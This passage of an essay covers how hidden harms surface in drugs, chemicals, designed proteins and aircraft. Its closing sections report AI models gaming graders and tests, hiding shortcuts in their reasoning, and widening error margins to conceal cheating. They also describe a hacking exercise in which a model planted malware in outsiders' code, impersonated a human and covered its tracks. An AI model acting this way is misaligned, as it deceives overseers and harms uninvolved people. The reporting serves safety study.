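- The first compared 3,218 patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar patients who had not. Over the whole period, current users had an 18% higher risk than past users. The difference first became statistically significant with three years of data.
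- The second compared each affected patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This gave an 83% higher risk overall, and a significant result with two years of data.

On the second result, regulators could have had a warning by May 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal.

That is probably optimistic. The second method always compares a later period with earlier ones, and use of a new drug tends to grow after its launch, so patients would be more likely to be taking rofecoxib in the later period even if it were harmless. This may partly explain why the estimated increase in risk was almost fourfold in the first two years and much smaller over the full five. The first method, which is less vulnerable to this problem, took a year longer.

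The researchers also knew which drug and which illnesses to examine. A regulator searching without that knowledge might compare 1,000 drugs with 100 illnesses, or 100,000 combinations. Even if every drug were harmless, about 2,500 combinations would show a statistically significant increase in risk by chance. Investigators could use a stricter threshold, but they would then need more data to detect a real harm, so more people would have to take the harmful drug first.

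### How often new risks emerge

New risks often emerge after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to their abstract, reproduced by katheride in *Hot Topics*, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one later safety event. Half of these drugs had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval.

Of the 123 events, 61 were new *boxed warnings* (the most prominent kind of warning on a US drug label), 59 were safety announcements, and only three were withdrawals. In most cases, then, doctors could continue to prescribe the drugs with more care, and the 32% figure doesn't mean that a third of new drugs were too dangerous to use. The study counts only risks that someone noticed and the FDA acted on, so it can't show how many went undetected.

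Drugs with *accelerated approval*, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit for serious diseases, had about 2.2 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures for cancer drugs in this group. Of 52 that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69%) had a safety action a median of 2.2 years later. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's because it also includes less serious additions to labels, which affected 33 of the drugs. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

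Required follow-up studies included safety analyses for 13 of these cancer drugs. Of those 13, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring helps find harm. Another possible explanation is that the FDA asked for these analyses when it was already worried about a drug.

### When surveillance works and when it fails

Surveillance can't protect the patients whose injuries provide the evidence, but it can protect later patients if the harm is limited in extent, visible, attributable to the drug and reversible by withdrawing the drug. The harms of drugs often meet these conditions. People take drugs one dose at a time, doctors can watch for illness and compare patients with the many similar people who don't take the drug, and a regulator can stop its sale.

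How well the limit works depends on how quickly use of the drug grows. Six people had received TGN1412 before its harm was obvious, while more than 80 million had taken rofecoxib. A restricted launch would reduce the number of people at risk, but it would also delay treatment for others and slow the collection of evidence about rare harms.

Some harms are not noticed until it is too late to reverse them. Attarwala reports that animals had tolerated fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, at doses a hundred times higher than those given to people, and that a pilot study of 43 patients treated for two or four weeks had shown no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers took all the patients off the drug, but seven more then developed severe liver damage. Five of them died and the other two needed transplants.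 The drug had probably become part of the DNA in patients' mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, so stopping the tablets did not remove it.

The trial's small size limited the number of deaths. If a drug with the same delay had gone on general sale after a short trial, many more people could have taken a fatal amount before anyone became ill. A longer test in a suitable animal might have revealed the danger. In later experiments, woodchucks with hepatitis B began to lose weight and show the same kind of damage at about the 12th week.

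The damage can also last for life. Graham estimates that thalidomide caused birth defects in 5,000 to 10,000 children born between 1957 and 1961. Withdrawing the drug prevented new cases but couldn't help those children. The evidence on recovery is less clear for rofecoxib. MDedge reports that when researchers followed the APPROVe patients for at least a year after treatment ended, the totals had risen to 76 events in the rofecoxib group and 46 in the placebo group. The gap had widened from 20 events to 30. This suggests that some of the extra risk may have continued for a time, although chance could also explain it.

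To tell whether a drug causes an illness, researchers need to compare people who took it with people who didn't. Rofecoxib was on sale for more than five years before it was withdrawn for raising the risk of heart attack and stroke, even though millions of people who hadn't taken it were available for comparison. If a product reached almost everyone at about the same time, researchers could only compare rates of illness before and after its release, and other changes in the same period could hide or mimic its effect.

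Even good evidence helps only if someone acts on it. Graham argued that the FDA treated a drug as safe until there was 95% certainty that it was harmful, and that the office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it. He was personally involved in the dispute he described, but his point about the burden of proof is sound, because a study too small to detect a harm can easily be mistaken for evidence of safety. With a lower standard of proof, though, regulators would sometimes withdraw useful drugs over false alarms. That risk is most worth accepting when patients have a good alternative or when the suspected harm is irreversible.

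## New substances and the lists of known hazards

Doctors look for a drug's harm in the people who take it. Checking users in the same way would not have revealed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were almost harmless to the people who used them, damaged the ozone layer many kilometers overhead.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could poison a household. In 1928, Thomas Midgley of General Motors and his colleagues looked for a nontoxic, nonflammable replacement. They chose CFC-12, which is methane with its four hydrogen atoms replaced by two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of the gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable. Animal tests also found very low toxicity.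 Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and by 1974 they were making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main kinds a year.

CFCs hardly react with anything, so they are safe to breathe, but nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock took a very sensitive detector on a voyage to the Antarctic and found CFC-11 in the air all along the route, at a few dozen parts per trillion. In a 1973 paper in *Nature*, he and two colleagues suggested using the gas to trace the movement of air, and said that its presence posed no conceivable hazard. Lovelock later explained that he had meant a toxic hazard, and he was right that such a small amount is not toxic.

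Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about these measurements and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. He and Mario Molina published an answer in 1974:

1. CFCs drift upward for years, because rain doesn't wash them out and nothing in the lower air breaks them down.
2. In the stratosphere, they meet ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground. It splits off a chlorine atom.
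3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>.
4. A loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>.

The freed chlorine atom then reacts with another ozone molecule. It can destroy tens of thousands of them before some other reaction binds the chlorine, so even concentrations of parts per trillion matter. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

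Rowland and Molina weren't trying to study ozone when they asked where a long-lived gas ends up. They pursued the question until they found what destroys the gas. Chemists can ask this about any substance without a list of harms, but they need to know enough about the places where it might go. They didn't know enough in 1930. The first chemical theory of the ozone layer appeared that year, and Lovelock didn't invent his detector until the 1950s.

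Even after 1974, nobody predicted the damage accurately. By the early 1980s, scientists using models estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy a few percent of the world's ozone. Then in 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. The models had left out reactions on the icy clouds of the polar winter, which turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

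In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to end it almost completely. The treaty has worked well, but the gases already in the air last for decades, so scientists expect ozone over the Antarctic to return to its 1980 level only in the 2060s.

Ozone depletion is now a standard entry on hazard lists. Chemists score each gas's ozone depletion relative to CFC-11, and the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs score about zero because they contain no chlorine. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Scientists had known since 1975 that CFCs trap heat, but the treaty had set limits only for ozone depletion, so a gas could meet them and still cause a known kind of harm.

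### How regulators screen new chemicals

Companies develop far more chemicals than anyone can test thoroughly on animals, so they and regulators often start by examining a chemical's structure. A *structural alert* is a group of atoms that past experiments have linked to a particular harm. One example is the epoxide, a triangle of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom. Its bonds are strained, so it opens easily and can attach to DNA, which may cause a mutation. Software compares a new molecule with a catalog of such groups.

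An alert is a reason to test a molecule, not proof that it is harmful. Neighboring atoms may shield an epoxide, for instance, so it never reaches DNA. The absence of alerts is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the molecule is harmless or that nobody has yet tested anything like it.

Statistical models draw on the same kind of past experiments. A researcher describes each tested chemical by a few numbers, such as its weight, how well it dissolves in fat and how many rings it contains. A program then finds the weights *b* that best separate the harmful chemicals from the harmless ones:

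score = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>)

The formula gives a probability for any molecule, even one that has nothing in common with the chemicals used to derive it. In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for models used in regulation. One principle addresses this problem by requiring every model to have a defined *domain of applicability*, the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable. Another requires the model to predict a defined outcome, such as mutations in bacteria.

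A clean result can sometimes replace a laboratory test. Under an international guideline on impurities in drugs, a company doesn't have to test whether an impurity causes mutations if neither a rule-based model nor a statistical model flags it. This seems reasonable for mutations, because researchers have tested thousands of chemicals for this effect and understand most of the reactions involved. Few other harms are as well documented.

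### Molecules outside a model's domain

One common way to define a domain is to measure how far a molecule lies from the chemicals used to build the model. For a model with a single number *x*, the measure is:

*h* = 1/*n* + (*x* − *m*)<sup>2</sup> / *S*

Here *n* is the number of chemicals used to build the model, *m* is their average *x*, and *S* is the sum of their squared distances from *m*. A common cut-off for such a model is 6/*n*.

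Suppose a model uses only molecular weight, and the 100 chemicals in its training data have an average weight of 300 with a standard deviation of 50. Then *S* is 250,000 and the cut-off is 0.06. A molecule with a weight of 350 has an *h* of 0.02, which is well inside the domain, while one with a weight of 450 has an *h* of 0.10, which is outside it. The model may still rate the heavier molecule as 95% likely to be safe, but that rating extends a trend into a region where the model has little data. A careful user would disregard this prediction and test the molecule in a laboratory.

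This measure depends only on the numbers that the model uses. A boron-containing molecule with a weight of 350 would count as inside the domain even if none of the 100 chemicals contained boron. Better methods also check whether each fragment of the molecule occurs in the original data.

No domain would have given a warning about CFCs, however well it was drawn. CFC-12 could have been well inside the domain of a model built on small gases and solvents, and the model's prediction of low toxicity would have been correct, but the model would not have predicted anything about ozone. A person with a broad knowledge of chemistry is needed to notice that an outcome is missing, even though software can calculate whether a molecule is unusual.

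AI design makes both problems more pressing. Companies want molecules that nobody has patented, and these tend to differ more from chemicals whose effects are known. If the design program also uses a toxicity model to discard harmful candidates, it will favor molecules whose toxicity the model underestimates, just as a search for radio chips favors layouts whose performance a neural network overestimates.

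### An AI-designed drug in patients

The best-known test of an AI-designed drug in patients so far gave fairly ordinary results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the enzyme TNIK as a target and to design rentosertib, a small molecule that blocks it. The company tested the drug in a phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. In the trial, 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs, took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks.

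| Group | Patients | With at least one medical problem |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Placebo | 17 | 12 (71%) |

Patients most often stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhea. At the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 milliliters, compared with an average fall of 20 milliliters with placebo. Both averages are very uncertain because there were so few patients.

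Doctors run blood tests for liver damage in almost every drug trial, and these tests work regardless of who or what designed the molecule. But only 54 patients took the drug, so by the rule of three, a harm that none of them had could still affect up to about one patient in 18. The trial was also short for a disease that needs years of treatment. Fialuridine's fatal liver damage didn't appear until the 13th week.

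### Proteins designed to bind

A catalog of dangerous groups of atoms helps little in screening designed proteins, because they consist of the same 20 amino acids as the proteins in food and in the human body. Whether a protein is dangerous depends on the order of its amino acids and the shape it folds into. Jin, Wu and Luo (2026), in *De Novo Synthesis in Cancer Immunotherapy*, point out that a protein of 200 amino acids has 20<sup>200</sup> possible sequences, only a tiny fraction of which have arisen through evolution. In *de novo* design, a program creates a protein from scratch instead of modifying a natural one, so even the most similar known protein may be very different.

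This matters for security as well as medicine. In 2025, researchers reported that software that screens synthetic DNA orders for resemblance to known hazards could miss some redesigned proteins. A patch later improved detection.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published laboratory results for proteins designed by their general-purpose AI models. Most of the designs were *minibinders*, small proteins meant to stick tightly to one target protein. Outside laboratories made the proteins and tested whether they stuck to their targets.

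| Designs | Tested | Bound | Targets with at least one binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | 1,320 | 354 (26.8%) | 14 of 15 |
| Anthropic, scorpion toxins, October | 211 | 17 (8.1%) | 4 of 5 |
| OpenAI, November | 322 | 35 (10.9%) | 5 of 5 |

The percentages don't show which company's models are better, because the targets and methods differed. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes Claude running existing specialist design programs for a day or two with almost no human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* emphasizes that its models worked out structures and sequences themselves by reasoning and writing code. But for the minibinders tested in the laboratory, GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes. Specialist models supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test, according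 to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report.

OpenAI's results were also uneven. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives 18 binders for one target and only one for another. In a further experiment that stayed closer to known proteins, GPT-6.2 rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound their target.

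These tests checked the designs against their specification, which was to bind a target. Anthropic calls a strong binder "just the first step" toward a drug, and oaoage lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety as tests still to come. In some cases, even the intended benefit has not yet been shown. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) explains that the October designs were meant to bind scorpion nerve toxins. A protein can bind a toxin without covering the part that does the damage, and nobody has shown that any of the 17 successful designs neutralizes venom, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026).

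For unlisted effects, the most important missing measurement is what else the proteins bind to. Claude screened its August candidates on a computer for novelty, variety, solubility and several other properties, mainly to find proteins that a laboratory could make and that would bind as intended. These screens would not have excluded a protein that also binds something in the heart.

Anthropic notes that strong binding reduces the risk of side effects, because a lower dose is enough. The formula for TGN1412's dose, *C*/(*C* + *K*), shows when this is true. Suppose a binder has a *K* (the concentration that occupies half of a protein) of 1 nanomole per liter for its target and 1,000 for some other protein. Occupying 90% of the target takes 9 nanomoles per liter, which occupies less than 1% of the other protein. If *K* for the target were 100 instead, the necessary concentration would be 900,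 enough to occupy 47% of the other protein. So Anthropic is right as long as the stronger binder doesn't also bind the other protein more tightly. If *K* were 1 for the target and 10 for the other protein, the low dose would still occupy 47% of the other protein. Only measuring how tightly the design binds that protein can distinguish the two cases.

Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders for TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, and some of them bound the human, monkey and mouse versions. This makes later safety tests easier, because researchers can study such a binder's effects in animals, where they may notice harms that nobody listed. But similar receptors don't guarantee similar effects. Monkeys tolerated the antibody TGN1412, which then caused severe inflammatory reactions in human volunteers.

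### Immune reactions to new proteins

The immune system may treat a new protein as foreign and produce *anti-drug antibodies*, which can clear the protein from the blood before it takes effect. This is a concern for sequences that no human body has encountered before. Software can search a design for *epitopes*, the parts of a protein that the immune system recognizes, but this screen also depends on a list of past problems. *Molecular Survival Strategies Against Kidney Filtration*, a review of ways to make protein drugs last longer in the body, warns that the search covers only known epitopes, and that a novel sequence could still provoke antibodies when patients receive it repeatedly.

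*De novo protein design*, a review of medical uses, lists immunology among the challenges of turning designed proteins into treatments. The most informative case in humans is NL-201, which its maker, Neoleukin Therapeutics, believed was the first fully *de novo* protein in clinical trials. Its designers used computational methods that predate today's AI models.

NL-201 imitates interleukin-2 (IL-2), a natural protein that stimulates immune cells to attack tumors. IL-2 is an effective but dangerous drug. One part of its receptor, called alpha, steers it toward the cells that restrain the immune system and toward the lining of blood vessels. According to *IL-2 based cancer immunotherapies*, NL-201 has a sequence unrelated to IL-2's and activates the rest of the receptor without binding alpha. In monkeys given weekly doses, it caused no detectable drop in blood pressure and no severe leakage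 from blood vessels. A few of the monkeys made antibodies to it, at low levels that didn't affect how well it worked.

Neoleukin stopped developing NL-201 in November 2022, citing the expected balance of benefit and risk and developments in rival IL-2 drugs (Neoleukin Therapeutics, 2022). Its chief executive told BioSpace that the drug would not have been "dramatically differentiated" from its competitors (*Neoleukin Drops de Novo Protein Therapeutic, Slashes Workforce*). The company's announcement also said that preliminary data showed no significant immune reaction, even after several cycles of treatment. Although this result is preliminary and reported by the company itself, it is evidence that a human body can tolerate an entirely new sequence over several cycles.

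A drug built from more familiar parts did much worse. Pfizer's PF-07209960 joined an antibody to an altered version of interleukin-15, another natural immune signal. *First-in-human phase I study to evaluate safety…* reports that 93.9% of patients developed antibodies to the drug. After repeated doses, most had too little of it in their blood to measure, so the researchers couldn't assess its safety over several cycles.

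Two drugs are too few to show whether novelty makes immune reactions more or less likely, but resemblance to a natural protein clearly doesn't guarantee safety. It can even add a danger, because antibodies to the drug may also block the natural protein. This happened in the 1990s to some healthy volunteers who received a slightly modified version of the protein that stimulates the body to make platelets, which help blood to clot. Their platelet counts fell. Because NL-201 is so unlike IL-2, antibodies to it are less likely to attack the patient's own IL-2.

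### Tests that work on unfamiliar substances

Several tests work on substances that don't resemble anything known. In the Ames test, which dates from the 1970s, researchers use bacteria that have lost the ability to make histidine, an amino acid they need to grow. They expose the bacteria to a chemical and put them on a plate with almost no histidine. Only bacteria with a mutation that restores the ability can form colonies, so extra colonies mean that the chemical causes mutations. Researchers often add liver extract, because the liver can turn a harmless chemical into a harmful one.

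A bacterial test for mutagens can detect one with a structure that no chemist has seen before. It therefore fills one gap in a hazard list, unfamiliar substances that cause a familiar harm, but it can't detect unfamiliar harms. Tests on whole animals can reveal many more kinds of harm, but they would have missed the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer, because it happened in the stratosphere.

Regulators can also restrict a substance for a property that isn't itself a harm. European law treats chemicals as a serious concern if they are very persistent and very prone to build up in living things. A chemical meets these criteria if, for example, half of it remains in water after 60 days and its concentration in fish is more than 5,000 times that in the water around them. Nobody has to show that it does any damage. The reasoning is that if such a substance later proves harmful, people won't be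 able to remove it. The rule is a sensible response to unlisted effects, although it would not have stopped CFCs, which persist but hardly build up in animals.

Limiting the dose also offers some protection. The guideline on drug impurities generally allows 1.5 micrograms a day of an impurity that causes or might cause mutations, even if nobody has measured its potency. Past data on carcinogens suggest that lifelong exposure at this level would cause at most about one extra cancer per 100,000 people. But the guideline excludes a few groups of exceptionally potent chemicals, including relatives of aflatoxin, a poison made by mold. Researchers identified those groups from past experience too. A small dose per person also doesn't rule out a large total effect. Nobody inhaled much CFC, but factories released hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year.

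### Special conditions for new aircraft designs

Aviation regulators have a procedure for designs they didn't foresee when they wrote their rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft against detailed standards, many of which it wrote after accidents. If a design has a novel or unusual feature that the standards don't adequately cover, the FAA must write *special conditions* meant to make the aircraft as safe as the ordinary standards would. The manufacturer must then show that the aircraft meets these conditions before it can enter service.

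The FAA's procedure resembles the OECD's principle on models, since under both, novelty is a reason to stop and check what the existing rules leave out. The FAA's procedure has the advantage that engineers examine the actual design and can demand new tests, whereas a domain of applicability only shows the user when not to trust a model's prediction.

The Boeing 787 shows how the procedure can go wrong. It was the first large airliner to rely on lithium-ion batteries for its main and backup electrical systems, and these batteries can overheat and burn. The FAA recognized this hazard and set special conditions in 2007 that, among other things, required the design to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours.

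In January 2013, a battery on a Boeing 787 caught fire on the ground in Boston, and nine days later a battery on another 787 gave off smoke in flight over Japan. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that many hours would have been about 1 in 20,000. Regulators grounded the fleet. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not allowed for the possibility that a short circuit inside one cell could overheat its neighbors and start a fire. Boeing had assumed the damage would stop at one cell, and the FAA had accepted that assumption.

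Special conditions therefore depend on engineers' understanding of the new design, and a wrong assumption can go undetected. Investigators never established what caused the short circuit in the Boston battery, but Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents smoke out of the aircraft. In January 2014, a cell failed in a 787 parked in Tokyo, and the damage stayed inside the box. Boeing could contain the damage without fully explaining the fault because it knew where the fault would occur and what form the harm would take.

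This gives the optimists a good argument about AI-designed machines and medicines, because a new design may fail for a new reason and still produce an effect that an ordinary test detects or an ordinary barrier contains. A new battery can still only burn, leak, burst or fail to supply power, and an engineer can protect against each of these without understanding the chemistry in detail. New drugs often harm organs that doctors already monitor, as rentosertib did.

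The argument is weaker for substances that spread. CFCs from spray cans escaped into the air, and the harm grew with the total amount released over decades. A cautious trial in one city would have shown no change in the ozone layer, however long the researchers watched.

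## How accidental effects differ from concealed ones

Midgley did not know that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to hide their diesels' emissions. The table compares the main cases so far and lists the deliberate ones near the bottom.

| Artifact | Kind of effect | What the specification check showed | What exposed the effect | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
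| AI agents' insecure programs | Accidental | Passed all functional tests | Attacks aimed at a known flaw | Flaw known beforehand |
| seL4 on real processors | Accidental | Proof valid for the modeled processor | Experiments on chips | About 5 years after the proof |
| Layzell's failed oscillators | Accidental | High scores | An oscilloscope | Not reported |
| TGN1412 | Accidental | Bound the intended receptor | Six volunteers fell ill | 90 minutes |
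| Rofecoxib | Accidental | Fewer stomach problems | A trial against a placebo | Over 5 years on sale |
| CFCs | Accidental | Not toxic or flammable | A chemist asked where the gas ends up | 44 years |
| Boeing 787 battery | Accidental | Accepted as meeting special conditions | Two failures in service | Under 100,000 flight hours |
| Volkswagen diesels | Concealed | Passed the official test | Measurements on ordinary roads | About 5 years |
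| xz Utils | Concealed | Software worked normally | Unexplained processor use | 5 weeks |
| Warhead program | Concealed, for a contest | Looked correct | Its author's explanation | Not measured |
| Chips with altered design files | Concealed, for an experiment | Not tested | Photographs compared with the files | 26 to 58 hours per chip |
| Yutong bus | No concealment shown | Met official requirements | Inspection in a mine | Found while the bus was new |

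Concealed effects were sometimes found sooner than accidental ones. The xz backdoor lasted five weeks, while the damage from CFCs went unsuspected for decades. But the table includes only effects that somebody found. An accidental harm often grows with use until people notice it, whereas an unused backdoor may give them nothing to notice. People discovered both real deceptions through measurements that the usual checks didn't include.

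### What a clean test record is worth

Accidental faults arise independently of the tester's plans, so a tester who tries more kinds of conditions will usually find more of them. Suppose a fault appears in only one of 30 settings, where it spoils one run in ten. A tester who runs all 3,000 tests in a single setting has only a 1-in-30 chance of picking the right one. Running 100 tests in each setting raises the chance of finding the fault to over 99.99%. But someone who knows which 30 settings the tester will use can hide a function by making it operate only in a different setting.

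The same clean record can therefore be good evidence against one kind of effect and almost no evidence against the other. Suppose a reviewer initially gives a program a 1% chance of having an accidental fault that affects one input in 1,000, and a separate 1% chance of having a backdoor with a secret 64-bit trigger. The reviewer runs 3,000 random tests, and all are clean. That would happen about 5% of the time with the fault, but almost always with the backdoor. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fault falls to:

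(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.05%

The probability of the backdoor stays at about 1%.

Unpredictable tests help against a deceiver, especially if the tester samples real use. A function that acts on most ordinary occasions will show up in such a sample unless it detects the measurement. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's software because it acted during ordinary driving and didn't detect that emissions were being measured. But random samples of real use can only put an upper bound on how often a concealed function acts, so they can't rule out one that activates only with its owner's key, like xz's backdoor.

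### Designs optimized against their tests

Some effects are neither accidental nor concealed. A search that keeps whatever scores well can select a design that exploits a gap in the test, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. Layzell's circuits that amplified nearby radio signals are an example.

Suppose a search produces a million candidates, of which 100 do the task and 1,000 pass the tests by a shortcut. Ten in eleven of the candidates that pass use a shortcut, though only one in 1,000 of the original candidates did. Repeating the same tests won't separate the two groups. New tests probably will, since the search did not select the shortcuts for passing them. The new tests gradually lose this advantage if the designer uses them to choose among candidates.

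AI models can also find such gaps by reading the test. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported asking OpenAI's o3 to make a program faster. The model wrote code that found the answer the grading program had already calculated, returned that answer and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behavior matched the user's intentions, it said no every time.

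*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the problem more directly. It changed programming tests to contradict the written task, so any program that passed had to violate the task. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests from the models reduced the rate to nearly zero. These models are old and the conflict was artificial, but the result for hidden tests is useful because a customer can often keep some tests private.

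Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this result as an example of why it doesn't normally penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

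Nobody at Google wanted the model to hide anything, and the result doesn't show that the model planned to. But as with deliberate concealment, a reviewer who reads the reasoning to look for shortcuts would miss more of them after this training than before. The value of a check therefore depends on whether anything selected the design to pass it, which can happen with or without intent.

### The July 2026 incident

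AI models have also deceived people to complete a task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave seven models a hacking exercise. Each model had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as retrieving protected data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules.

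In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of the worst run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the exercise contacted GitHub, and concluded that it could attack the machine by adding malware to a project there. The project belonged to people unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change, emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user, and created another account to vouch for the change.

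An outside developer ran other code from Mythos 5 in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers, who did not accept the change. When people challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The unauthorized actions began on July 25. UK AISI discovered the run on July 28 because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

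Both organizations trace the behavior to the task. UK AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior, but notes that models sometimes broke the rules even when they had the information to solve the task properly. Anthropic calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and says it had not previously seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. It judges the overreach itself somewhat less serious than in an earlier incident, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions left those methods little chance of working.

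Anthropic also replayed the run many times without real internet access. In replays that started early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, or 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" kept it going.

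*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's own replays. UK AISI started them just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5, when asked, usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. These results seem compatible with those from Anthropic's replays, in which a warning worked well only when it came early.

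Mythos 5's explanations were also biased. For instance, it wrote that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, although they don't have the training information to confirm that.

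They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The rate was 1% or lower for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. These lower rates may overstate progress, because the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as intended). They may behave worse when they don't suspect a test, just as Volkswagen's cars polluted more outside emissions tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the responses it received as fabricated.

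### Whether models hide functions in what they are asked to make

The incident shows that a model can write disguised malicious code and lie to the person reviewing it, without anyone telling it to deceive. However, the victims were outsiders. UK AISI had asked Mythos 5 to solve a hacking exercise, and the model used the malware to do so. It did not hide a secret function in a program that someone had requested. All of UK AISI's experiments involved hacking exercises, so the 60% figure can't serve as an estimate of how often a requested chip, drug or program would contain a backdoor.

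Souly, Kirk and colleagues ran a more relevant test in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They checked whether four AI models working as coding assistants in an AI lab would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases. This is reassuring, but the models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, which are well behind current models. A refusal to help, which two of the models often gave, is also much easier to recognize than competent sabotage.

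*Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes the closest example of hiding something from a user, which involves an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and submitted it, then deliberately widened the stated margin of error so the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. The answer was right, so checking it would not have revealed how the model got it. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete the task by improper means, not pursuing a hidden goal, and did not see this behavior in the final version.

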